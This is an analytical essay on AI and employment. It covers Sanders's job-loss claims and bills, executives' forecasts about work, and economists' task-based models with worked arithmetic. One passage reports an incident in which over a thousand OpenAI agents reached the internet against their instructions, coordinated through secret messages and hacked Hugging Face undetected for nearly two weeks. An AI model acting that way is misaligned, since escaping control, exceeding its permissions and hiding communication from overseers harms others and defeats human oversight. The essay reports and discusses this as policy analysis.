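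The claim that AI "could replace nearly 100 million jobs" rests on a chatbot's estimates that machines could do many of the tasks in those jobs, and on the staff's assumption that employers would cut a corresponding share of their workers. The method leaves out what the machines would cost, whether the law would allow them, how much demand would grow and what new jobs would appear. The number could also be higher, since AI may turn out to be more capable than GPT-4.1's estimates suggest.

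The staff admitted much of this, writing that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that their "basic analysis" had all the limitations of ChatGPT and described "one potential future" in which companies pushed ahead aggressively. But in his Fox News op-ed, Sanders introduced his account of the coming decade as "what's likely to happen" unless Congress acted, and in February he called the report "well-researched". Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) mentioned ChatGPT in the text but not in the headline.

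Sanders's defense is that a danger this large deserves planning even if the predictions are too high. A week after Georgetown, he asked what would happen to tens of millions of Americans if Musk, Gates and Hinton were "even half right". His staff also had an answer to the objection that they had ignored new jobs. They wrote that a factory worker "cannot be told to learn to code" if AI takes the coding job as well. Hinton makes the same argument about displaced workers, and both versions depend on AI that can do nearly everything, which is their weakness.

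The defense is a good reason to prepare for large job losses, but it does not make the figure of 97 million more reliable. Half of that figure would be a sensible low estimate if the figure were a measurement with a known margin of error, but it isn't. The report is more useful as a list of occupations whose tasks may change.

### From jobs to loss of control

In early 2026, Sanders still talked about jobs first. On 20 February he appeared at Stanford University with Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman for Silicon Valley, after the two met technology executives they declined to name. Gambino reported in the Guardian article *‘Slow this thing down’* that Sanders read out executives' predictions there too, and asked what people would do with their lives if work stopped being an important part of them. He called AI and robotics "neither good nor bad" and said the question was whether a handful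 of billionaires or the general public would benefit.

Sanders kept the same order in his Senate speech five days later. He discussed unemployment first, the effect of chatbots on children second, and the risk that people could lose control of AI third. He cited Hinton, who had told him there was "a real chance" of losing control.

That spring Sanders held a press conference with the leaders of several large unions, again mainly about jobs. In *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, Shapero reported for The Hill that Sanders asked how anyone could "throw millions of people out on the street" without a plan. Shawn Fain, the president of the United Auto Workers, compared AI to the North American Free Trade Agreement and its "false promises of shared prosperity". The comparison is useful because trade with Mexico made many goods cheaper for everyone, while the job losses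 fell on particular factory towns. AI could likewise ruin some groups of workers without raising the national unemployment rate much.

Sanders's emphasis was already beginning to shift from workers to safety. In his February speech, he had said that a halt to new data centers would give Congress time to make sure AI benefits workers, and had put safety second. When he announced the bill for the halt on 25 March, his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* described the bill's purpose as "to ensure the safety of humanity".

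On 29 April Sanders convened a panel that dealt mainly with human survival. The physicist Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the AI researcher David Krueger of the University of Montreal took part, and Zeng Yi and Xue Lan joined by video from China. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) quotes Sanders calling AI "a runaway train with no brakes". All four panelists agreed that warnings such as Hinton's, of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, were not overstated. Xue objected to talk of a race between the United States and China, which he called an "inaccurate narrative", and said the two countries shared an interest in safety research.

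In June, when Sanders proposed public ownership of half of the largest AI companies, he still named jobs first among the things AI threatened. But an incident in July dominated his statements for the rest of the summer. More than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got onto the internet against their instructions, coordinated through secret messages and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to Sanders's office.

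In a letter of 10 August, Sanders (2026) asked Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to pause AI development. The letter is about machines escaping control and AI that had helped create new viruses. It mentions neither unemployment nor Hinton, so it is a separate warning from the one at Georgetown.

Sanders again based his argument on the companies' own statements. All three had promised to pause or stop development under certain conditions. OpenAI, for example, had said it would "halt further development" if its AI reached a "critical" level of capability before strong safeguards were in place. "That moment is here," Sanders wrote. The July incident shows that the safeguards were poor, but it does not prove that OpenAI's models had reached the level the company meant. Sanders's objection to the arrangement itself is stronger, because each company decides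 for itself whether the conditions for pausing or stopping have been met.

### The September briefing and the bill

On 16 September, ten months after Georgetown, Sanders brought Hinton to the Capitol to speak privately to senators of both parties. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reported that the other speakers would be Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face hack. Sanders invited his colleagues to discuss the hack and "the extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". He also referred them to a post by Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic because he thought that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, took the dangers seriously.

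No one from an AI company was on the list of speakers. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* contrasts this with the Senate's 2023 forums, where senators asked technology executives what rules they could accept. Keeping the companies out meant senators heard from people with less to gain from the rules, but it also left nobody to dispute the speakers' account. Afterwards, Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures.

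A week later, on 23 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval to release such systems. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti gave it little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress.

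Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and shares Sanders's fears, praised the ban's sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The bill's definition of superintelligence is the difficult part. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any AI that can "match or exceed" people's cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Most people use the word for something far beyond human ability, but under this definition a machine that only equals people would be illegal. Existing systems might qualify. On 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the company's president thought it might count as artificial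 general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but a court would have to apply the definition.

The announcements of the bill are about catastrophe and do not mention jobs, but the ban would also do a great deal for workers. Hinton's argument that displaced workers will have nowhere to go depends on AI being at least as capable as people. The bill would forbid such AI, and the argument would no longer apply if the ban worked. Employers could still replace people with less capable AI, so the ban would not help a clerk whose employer needs a fifth as many people to answer letters.

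Sanders also kept his argument about ownership. When he announced the bill, he said that humanity's future should not depend on "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs." In 2025 he had complained that these owners would take workers' jobs and keep the money. By September 2026 he was complaining that they were risking everyone's lives. Both times, he objected to a few people making decisions that could harm everyone else.

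### Steering and braking

Hinton and Sanders are both alarmed about AI, but they propose different remedies. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarizes an interview that Hinton gave the Atlantic the day after the bill came out. Hinton said regulation should work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, and that its purpose was not to stop people "getting rich by developing things". He wanted the government to have independent evaluators test AI models. Sanders wants a pause now and a permanent ban on the most capable systems.

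Hinton's and Sanders's positions are closer than the metaphor suggests. Hinton told the Atlantic that lawmakers at the briefing had responded well to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration. That agency keeps a new drug off the market until the maker has shown that it is safe and effective, so regulation on this model includes a brake. Sanders's new department would approve AI systems in much the same way. In October 2025, Hinton had also signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

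They differ more on wealth. Hinton blames capitalism for the harm he expects AI to do to workers, but he accepts that developers will get rich. Sanders sees the concentration of wealth as a danger in itself, because it gives a few people the power to decide what happens to everyone else. Khanna is closer to Hinton on method and to Sanders on wealth. At Stanford he opposed a moratorium on data centers and wanted to "steer" AI, but he also warned of a "new gilded age".

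### The objection that warnings are advertising

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from Sanders's own side of politics. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, published in the American socialist magazine Jacobin on 16 September 2026, Richard Seymour argued that AI insiders who warn of human extinction are telling investors that their work is supremely important. By this logic, a machine that could destroy everyone must be worth a large share of society's money. Critics on the left call this "criti-hype", criticism that spreads the industry's own exaggerations. Branko Marcetic added in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that exaggerated claims have encouraged people to use AI in war and health care before it was ready.

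Leigh Phillips replied to the charge of criti-hype in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), published the day after Seymour's article. Phillips accepts that companies exaggerate but argues that the dangers are real and that the left should confront them with both organized labor and state regulation. Phillips also objects to treating whistleblowers as "tech bros" and blue-collar workers as "class traitors".

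Phillips has the stronger argument about loss of control. A warning can be true even if an executive profits from it, and the criticism does not fit Coxon, who gave up his job. The Hugging Face hack was also poor advertising, because few customers want a product that breaks into other companies' computers.

Seymour's suspicion is more convincing when applied to jobs, which are not the main subject of his article. The companies sell their AI by claiming it will replace workers, and Sanders reads these claims aloud as testimony. He gives them free publicity whenever he repeats them without asking how well the products work.

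That publicity may hurt workers. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse*, from a network of left-wing legal scholars, argues that employers use the threat of replacement to make people accept lower pay and more intensive work, and that some companies quietly rehired staff they claimed to have replaced. Workers who believe the threat can be pressured this way even if AI could not do their jobs. That supports Sanders's view of how owners behave, but it also gives him a reason to stop using the figure of 100 million.

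## What Huang, Gates, Musk and other executives predict about work

The executives whose words Sanders reads aloud disagree with one another about work, though Fortune opened its story about Hinton with three of them as if they agreed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia expects AI to change every job and expects people to have more work than they do now. Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft, said that the world would not need people "for most things". Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX predicts this too, but he also expects work to become a choice and promises that nobody will need a wage.

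### Huang expects busier people

Huang made his prediction on 28 August 2025 on the Fox Business program The Claman Countdown, the day after Nvidia reported quarterly sales of $46.7 billion. The host, Liz Claman, asked whether every country would adopt a four-day week because AI had made workers so productive. According to Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Will Actually Make Us Busier in the Future*, Huang answered that "we are going to be busier in the future than now", because companies have more ideas than they can pursue and AI will let them pursue more. He then said a four-day week would probably come too, and that he was hopeful for it. The one thing he called certain was that "every job will be changed as a result of AI".

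*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will ‘probably’ bring 4-day work weeks* (Lichtenberg, 2025), Fortune's first report, included Huang's remark about being busier. Fore left that remark out of the Hinton story, so its readers saw Huang predict more leisure, although he had mostly predicted more work.

If AI takes over a fifth of the hours in an office of 100 people, the employer can dismiss 20 of them, give everyone a day off each week, or keep everyone for five days and take on more work. Only the dismissals would add to unemployment. Huang mostly expects employers to take on more work, with some reduction in the working week.

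Huang became more insistent in 2026. At an event for start-up founders in San Francisco in late July, he said that "the narrative about AI destroying jobs is exactly backwards", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks, not jobs*. He argued that if AI writes the code, companies will hire more software engineers, because they have a large backlog of ideas. Hinton accepts that demand is elastic in this way in health care but considers it an exception, whereas Huang thinks the same is true of most of the economy. Neither has offered measurements. Huang does accept that some jobs will disappear.

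He also expects AI to create work for the electricians, plumbers and builders needed for data centers. In September 2025 he said that skilled trades would have to keep "doubling and doubling and doubling every single year" (Fortune, 2026). The United States has roughly 800,000 electricians. Eight doublings would bring that to over 200 million, more than the whole labor force. The demand is real, but it can't keep doubling every year for long, and much of the work ends when the building is finished.

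### Gates changed his mind

Gates made his remark on The Tonight Show while promoting a memoir. KFuture Media's *Bill Gates Predicts AI Will Replace Key Human Roles Within a Decade* gives the date as 4 February 2025. The host, Jimmy Fallon, had asked whether the world would still need humans. Laptop Mag's *Bill Gates says humans will not be needed for "most things"* includes more of his answer. "Well, we'll decide," Gates said, and he gave baseball as an example of something people would keep for themselves, since nobody wants to watch computers play it. But he said that making things, moving things and growing food would over time become "basically solved problems".

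Reporters then added a deadline to Gates's remark. *Bill Gates*, a CNBC article on the website of the Dallas station NBC DFW, says he predicted that AI will make humans unnecessary for most things within ten years. In the passages it quotes, Gates applied the ten years to medical advice and tutoring, which he expected to become free. For physical work he said only "over time". Coacci (2025), in *Forget the four-day workweek, Elon Musk predicts you won't have to work*, says Gates forecast a two-day week in less than a decade. That seems to come from Gates asking Fallon whether people should "just work like 2 or 3 days a week".

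Gates was still relaxed about jobs that summer. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that higher productivity could free people to have smaller school classes or longer vacations, "so it's not a bad thing". In his annual letter of January 2026, he predicted that the effect on jobs would grow over the next five years (Pringle, 2026) and, according to GeekWire, named warehouse work and phone support as the next to change.

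On 26 August 2026, Gates published a much darker essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026). He writes that AI will be either "the greatest equalizer ever invented" or the worst source of injustice. HCAMag's *Bill Gates calls for human-reserved jobs as AI reshapes work* quotes his prediction that "many jobs will disappear forever" and says he expects serious disruption in medicine, law, middle management and manufacturing within ten years.

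Gates explained his view in a New York Times interview, which also appeared as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). He said earlier technologies created more jobs than they destroyed, but AI is "utterly, absolutely, completely, totally different". He said it will spread through the whole economy, so no industry will have much room for workers who lose their jobs in another. He called mass job losses inevitable unless somebody deals with the problem. Recent progress, above all Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had changed his mind. Programming is the subject Gates knows best, and he now considers the tool better at it than he is.

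Fortune had republished its Hinton story ten days before the essay, still with the talk-show remark, which was by then 18 months old.

### Musk expects work to become a hobby

Musk spoke about work becoming optional twice in November 2025. On the 19th, at the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington, he said that work would be optional in the long term, "maybe it's 10, 20 years", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades*. Huang told the same audience that "everybody's jobs will be different", eWeek's *Jensen Huang and Elon Musk Say AI Will Rewrite Work* (2025) reported.

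Fortune's "less than 20 years" comes from the second occasion, a podcast with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath on 30 November. Musk compared future work to growing vegetables at home, which some people enjoy even though buying them is easier. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he also conceded that people may play the clip back in 20 years and call the prediction ridiculous. He said he was confident in it, provided AI and robotics keep advancing.

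Musk expects a "universal high income", his phrase for a future in which AI makes everyone well off without work. He told Kamath that money will eventually disappear because people will be able to have any goods or services they can think of. Fortune (2025) reasonably asked who would get the larger home in the better location if there were no money. Robots could build many more houses, but not all of them could be in the most desirable places.

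Musk expects prices to fall once AI makes output grow faster than the supply of money. Lower prices help people who have some income or savings, but people with neither still couldn't buy food. Even if goods are abundant, somebody therefore has to pay for the universal high income.

### Whether Hinton thinks they are right

Fore's claim that Hinton considers all three predictions likely lacks supporting quotations, and the dates are also a problem. Hinton spoke at Georgetown the day before Musk appeared at the Saudi forum and twelve days before Musk appeared on Kamath's podcast. He cannot have been responding to either appearance, or to the sentence Fortune printed above his remarks, which did not yet exist. Musk had been saying similar things for years, however, and Hinton may well have known that.

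The predictions also conflict. Huang expects people to be busier than ever, while Musk expects them to work only for pleasure within 20 years. Both could be right only if the busier period comes first and ends within that time.

| Who | Number of jobs | Income | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Some go, more appear | Most people earn it by working | Change has begun; no date for the four-day week |
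| Gates, February 2025 | Far fewer needed | Left open | "Over time" |
| Gates, August 2026 | Many gone forever | Depends on what governments do | Major disruption within ten years |
| Musk | None needed | High for everyone, without work | Less than 20 years |
| Hinton | Far more lost than created | Most people poorer under present rules | No date |

Hinton's prediction about the number of jobs is much closer to those of Gates and Musk than to Huang's. Since August 2026, Gates has made almost the same argument as Hinton, including the claim that displaced workers will have nowhere to go. He also wrote that once one company has used AI and robots to cut its prices, its competitors "will feel immense pressure to do the same".

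Hinton and Musk both expect machines to do nearly all the work, but Musk assumes the wealth will reach everyone, while Hinton expects the owners to keep most of it. Hinton also doubts that the owners think much about where AI is leading. "For the owners of the companies, what's driving the research is short-term profits," he told Fortune in August 2025, in an interview the magazine republished as *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026). Gates wrote in his January letter that "in a mathematical sense" people should be able to share out the gains so that everyone benefits, which doesn't guarantee that they will.

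Even with the same machines and the same number of jobs, the unemployment rate would differ between Musk's future and Hinton's. In Musk's, people without jobs have money and don't look for work, so the rate could be close to zero while hardly anyone works. In Hinton's, they need a wage and keep looking, so the rate rises sharply. Work is optional only for people who can live without a wage, and Hinton fears that people who need one won't find work. "Elon Musk is right" is therefore a poor summary of Hinton's view.

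### Amodei and Suleyman on office jobs

Other executives have predicted harm, and they expect it sooner. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Lichtenberg later wrote that Amodei had predicted the end of 50% of white-collar work, omitting "entry-level" and making the forecast several times larger.

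The two parts of Amodei's forecast are consistent only at the lower end of its unemployment range of 10% to 20%. About 4.2% of the US labor force of 170 million was unemployed in May 2025. A 10% rate would mean roughly 10 million more unemployed people, and a 20% rate roughly 27 million more.

| Unemployment rate | Additional unemployed | Entry-level office jobs needed, if half disappear |
|---|---|---|
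| 10% | 10 million | 20 million |
| 20% | 27 million | 54 million |

About 100 million Americans work in management, professional, office and sales jobs. Of those jobs, 20 million could plausibly be entry-level, but 54 million is too many. To reach 20% unemployment, AI would also have to displace many experienced staff or manual workers.

The same arithmetic supports a warning from Salman Khan, who runs the online education charity Khan Academy. Khan said that if white-collar work shrank by even 10%, "it's going to feel like a depression" (Angelo, 2026, *The godfather of AI predicts mass unemployment is on its way*). Ten million people would lose their jobs, and if all of them kept looking for work and found none, unemployment would rise from the 4.3% that Angelo reports to about 10%, as high as in 2009. That is far below the rate in the Great Depression, but a fairly small loss of office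 work would cause a very bad recession.

Amodei has since softened his forecast and now says that automation may expand what people are responsible for, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. But his description of AI is still closer to Hinton's argument than any other executive's. In a passage that Sanders read into the Congressional Record (2026), Amodei called AI "a general labor substitute for humans" rather than a substitute for specific jobs. If he is right, AI could also do the new jobs.

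Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave the shortest timeline. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most of the tasks that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers do at a computer. Others repeated the claim in broader terms. Two weeks later, Sanders told the Senate that Suleyman had said this about most white-collar work, and in May Fortune used the phrase "all white-collar work" in a headline.

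Suleyman originally referred to tasks, and an accountant whose software prepares every tax return may still have to question the client and sign the result. But he does expect AI to replace workers eventually. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, which NBC DFW quotes, he wrote that AI tools would help people only temporarily and were "fundamentally labor replacing".

### Zuckerberg's abundance of jobs

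Mark Zuckerberg of Meta predicts the opposite. He previewed his case on 23 July 2026 and published it in full on 10 August, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). Also on 10 August, Sanders asked him, Amodei and Sam Altman to pause AI development.

In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg gives several reasons to expect "an abundance of jobs in the future". He says that people always want new things, and that a generation ago nobody worked as an app developer or social media creator. He expects new occupations such as "personal biologists", who would use AI to design treatments for individual patients. He also expects computing power to remain limited, so he thinks it will make more sense to use it for valuable inventions than for automating existing jobs.

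Zuckerberg also expects companies to become smaller and more numerous. That keeps people employed only if there are enough new companies to make up for the smaller staffs. If the average company needs a tenth of its present staff, there must be ten times as many companies, and all of them need customers. He thinks AI will make starting a business much easier, which is reasonable, but he doesn't estimate how many will survive.

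Zuckerberg expects plenty of jobs if AI mainly helps individuals do more, which is how he describes Meta's own products. If the companies that focus on automating office work take the lead, he writes, people will have "a much harder transition". He and Hinton could therefore agree about what happens if employers use AI chiefly to save on wages. Meta had recently laid off 8,000 people, as the Indian newspaper Madhyamam pointed out in its report on the essay.

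### The forecasts and the calendar

| Forecast | Made | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: half of entry-level office jobs could go | May 2025 | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| Suleyman: AI automates most office tasks | February 2026 | February to August 2027 |
| Musk: output grows faster than the money supply | November 2025 | By November 2028 |
| Gates: medical advice and tutoring become free | February 2025 | By February 2035 |
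| Musk: work becomes optional | November 2025 | By November 2045, perhaps as early as 2035 |

As of December 2026, none of these forecasts has reached its final date. The earliest date in Amodei's range passed in May without job losses near the scale he described, but the range has more than three years left. Suleyman's forecast is the next that can be tested, in August 2027. That deadline counts from February 2026 rather than from Fortune's headline in May, which would give him three extra months. The result may still be hard to judge, because AI might be able to do most office tasks by then while most offices still pay people to do them.

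Angelo also reports that Musk thought artificial general intelligence could arrive as early as 2026. Whether it has arrived depends on the definition, as the argument over OpenAI's Astra showed. Huang and Zuckerberg gave no dates for the new jobs they predict, so their predictions can't be checked against a deadline.

### What the speakers gain

Each of these executives has a motive for what he says. Huang sells AI chips, and fear of unemployment could lead to laws that reduce his sales. When Gates proposed taxing robots and the use of AI, Huang objected within days, according to Fortune (2026). Musk's Tesla is developing a humanoid robot that he expects to be the biggest product ever, and his pay package, potentially worth $1 trillion, includes a target of a million robots. Amodei and Suleyman sell AI to employers, who may pay more for it if they think it can replace staff. Zuckerberg's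 essay was part of a campaign that portrayed Meta's rivals as fearmongers, according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026).

Gates told the New York Times that he is freer to speak because he no longer runs a company. He also admitted that his wealth and his history at Microsoft might make him a flawed messenger. He gave the interview as he was returning to public life after a long scandal.

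Executives' financial interests don't show who is right, because they could lead executives to either overstate or understate the threat to jobs. Some of Sanders's critics on the left think executives predict disaster to impress investors. Gates believes executives who are privately worried keep quiet for the same reason. He described them as telling one another that such talk is "bad for us" when they have the next trillion dollars to raise. The softer statements of 2026 fit his account. Altman, who once said even a chief executive's job was at risk, said in May that there would be no "jobs apocalypse". But he and Amodei may also have softened their forecasts because the job losses had not come.

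A prediction is weaker evidence when the speaker has an interest in making it. Huang would probably predict more jobs whether or not he expected them, so his argument about the backlog of ideas has to be judged on its merits, not on his authority. Suleyman's deadline is weak evidence for the same reason. Gates's warning deserves somewhat more weight, because he gave up a comfortable opinion that he had held in public only a year earlier. But he was shocked by a programming tool, and his forecast covers nurses, managers and factory workers, whose jobs he knows much less well.

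## The economists' case that jobs will change more than disappear

Most economists who study work are less alarmed than Gates. In May 2026 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein described them in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen* as "quite sceptical that mass joblessness is on the horizon". They expect AI to take over many tasks but think most people will keep working, often in changed jobs and sometimes for lower pay.

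Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University told the Washington Post in August 2026 that he expects an unemployment rate in 2030 that "looks unremarkable", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). He also called the harm to entry-level jobs "real, persistent and widening". Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, is "reasonably confident (not 100% sure)" that AI will not cause a period of unemployment as bad as 2009 to 2013 that lasts even longer. David Autor of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) told the Guardian that "the world is not changing as fast as they predicted", as reprinted in MIT SHASS's *The AI jobs apocalypse probably isn’t coming anytime soon* (2026).

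Daron Acemoglu, also of MIT, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs was "still unrealistic". But he thought AI would "definitely" be able to do 10% of jobs within ten years, and that the disruption would be huge. The newsletter's summary says Acemoglu considers 10% job displacement likely, but the quotation is about what AI will be able to do. Even if all those jobs disappeared over the decade, the United States would lose about 1.6 million a year, compared with roughly 20 million layoffs and dismissals in an ordinary year. That would be very hard on workers in those occupations, but other employers might well be able to hire them.

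These economists still take the risk to jobs seriously. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including Acemoglu and 15 other Nobel laureates, signed a letter that named "large-scale job displacement" among AI's risks, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Their case against mass unemployment is strongest for AI that can do many tasks but leaves some to people.

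### How automation can raise the demand for labor

The usual starting point is a model by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, the two economists whose work on wages Sanders's staff cited. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a range of tasks. To make and sell a shirt, somebody or something has to design it, spin the yarn, weave the cloth, keep the accounts and drive the truck. People do some of these tasks and machines do the rest. What employers pay for labor in total is then

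wage bill = value of output × labor share

When a machine takes over a task, the labor share falls. This is the displacement effect. But the machine also makes production cheaper, so output grows and employers need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. New tasks raise the labor share again by giving people work that did not exist before.

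In the simplest version of the model, the labor share equals the share of tasks that people do. The table starts with a made-up economy in which people do 60 of every 100 tasks. Machines then take over 10 of those 60.

| Case | Output | Labor share | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Machines take ten tasks, output grows 5% | 105 | 50% | 52.5 |
| Machines take ten tasks, output grows 25% | 125 | 50% | 62.5 |
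| Output grows 5%, and people gain ten new tasks | 105 | 60% | 63 |

Without new tasks, output has to grow by a fifth for workers' total pay to return to its earlier level. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that the technologies most dangerous to workers are mediocre ones, which they call "so-so". These are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace, so they do less to help the rest of the economy grow than excellent machines, which cut costs much further. Their example is automated customer service. The saving is also small when the displaced workers were badly paid, so Hinton's call center workers come close to the model's worst case.

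The model does not determine whether a smaller wage bill means fewer jobs or lower pay. If wages fall and people accept the lower pay, the wage bill could drop from 60 to 52.5 without any rise in unemployment.

### When AI does 40% of an occupation's tasks

Suppose 100 people prepare tax returns, and AI takes over 40% of their tasks, which fill 40% of their working time. Each return now needs 60% of the labor it used to. If customers want the same number of returns, 60 people can prepare them all. The number of returns has to grow by two-thirds for all 100 to keep their jobs.

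Whether it grows that much depends on how far the price falls and on the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity sold by about 2%. With a constant elasticity,

workers = 100 × 0.6 × (new price ÷ old price)^(−elasticity)

Both columns of results assume that the AI is free. In the first, wages are the firm's only cost and the firm passes the whole saving on to customers. In the second, wages are half of the cost, so the price falls by only 20%.

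| Elasticity of demand | Workers if the price falls 40% | Workers if the price falls 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 77 | 67 |
| 1 | 100 | 75 |
| 2 | 167 | 94 |
| 3 | 278 | 117 |

Hinton's clinic needed an elasticity above 1 to gain staff, but that threshold applies only in the first column. In the second, it is about 2.3. If the firm keeps the saving as profit, the price doesn't fall and 40 people lose their jobs whatever the elasticity. The answer to Sanders's question about who keeps the gains therefore also affects how many jobs survive.

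Lower prices probably wouldn't create much more work for tax preparers, since hardly anyone would file more returns just because filing got cheaper. Many more people might hire an architect if the fee fell by 40%. The economists' optimism about employment depends on enough occupations being like the architect's. For most kinds of work that AI is about to make cheaper, nobody has measured how much demand rises when prices fall.

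Amodei was more hopeful in May 2026, when he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, then "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers might instead have less work, so firms would need fewer of them. Demand would have to grow much more in this case than in the previous one. By the same arithmetic, it would have to grow tenfold to keep everyone in full-time work, unless lawyers used the extra time to do the remaining 10% more thoroughly.

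### Why a count of tasks is not a count of jobs

Sanders's staff estimated job losses from tasks, ignoring both demand and how the tasks in a job fit together. Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, write that "labor markets price jobs, not tasks", and that the effect of AI depends on how costly it is to separate a task from the rest of the job. Radiology is their standard example of a job whose tasks are hard to separate.

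The effect of automation on jobs also depends on which tasks are automated, not just how many. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare two groups of American clerks whose work looked equally easy to computerize 40 years ago. Software took over the filing and simple arithmetic of accounting clerks and left them the difficult cases. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so wages rose by 39% and employment fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems took over the difficult tracking and pricing. That left mostly counting and stocking, which almost anyone could do, so employment rose by 175% and wages fell by 13%.

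Jobs with few tasks are the most at risk from automation. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas of the University of Chicago and a co-author compare a management consultant with a long-haul truck driver. AI can help with many of the consultant's tasks, so consulting scores high on the usual measures of exposure to AI, but clients still want someone to talk to. Truck driving scores lower, but once a truck can drive itself, most of the job is gone. Employers also have more reason to pay for self-driving trucks, because they eliminate the driver's whole wage.

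For jobs with many tasks, Imas and the co-author use a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. If AI does two of a job's five equally long tasks, the worker has two-thirds more time for each of the other three. If quality rises in proportion to time, the combined value of those three becomes (5/3)³, or about 4.63, times what it was. Even if AI does its two tasks only half as well as the worker did, the value of the whole job is 0.5² × 4.63 times what it was, an increase of about 16%.

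That assumption is generous, because a lawyer who spends two-thirds longer thinking about a case will seldom have a strategy that is two-thirds better. If the extra time brought no improvement, the total would fall to a quarter. The mechanism is plausible but probably much weaker than the formula implies.

A reader of the essay argued that employers have little reason to automate one task of 20 while they still have to pay someone for the other 19, but a strong reason to automate the last one left. The reader told office workers that they would become more and more valuable "until suddenly, you're not". If that is right, rising pay in an occupation is poor evidence that the occupation is safe. Luis Garicano also expects a sudden change. The newsletter post *May Your Job Be Messy* describes his "autonomy threshold", below which AI assists a worker and above which it takes over completely.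 AI is already crossing it for single, easily checked tasks, such as drafting a routine contract clause.

### Bottlenecks and the programmers

A bottleneck is a step that limits the output of the whole process. If writing code takes 40% of a programmer's week and AI reduces that time to zero, the programmer can finish at most about 1.67 times as much software (1 ÷ 0.6). Further improvements in AI coding can't raise that limit, because the programmer's other work still takes as long as before.

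Programming is the best place to look for bottlenecks, since programmers adopted AI early and their tools record almost everything they do. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who took up AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

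| What they counted | After adopting AI, as a multiple of before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review (pull requests) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

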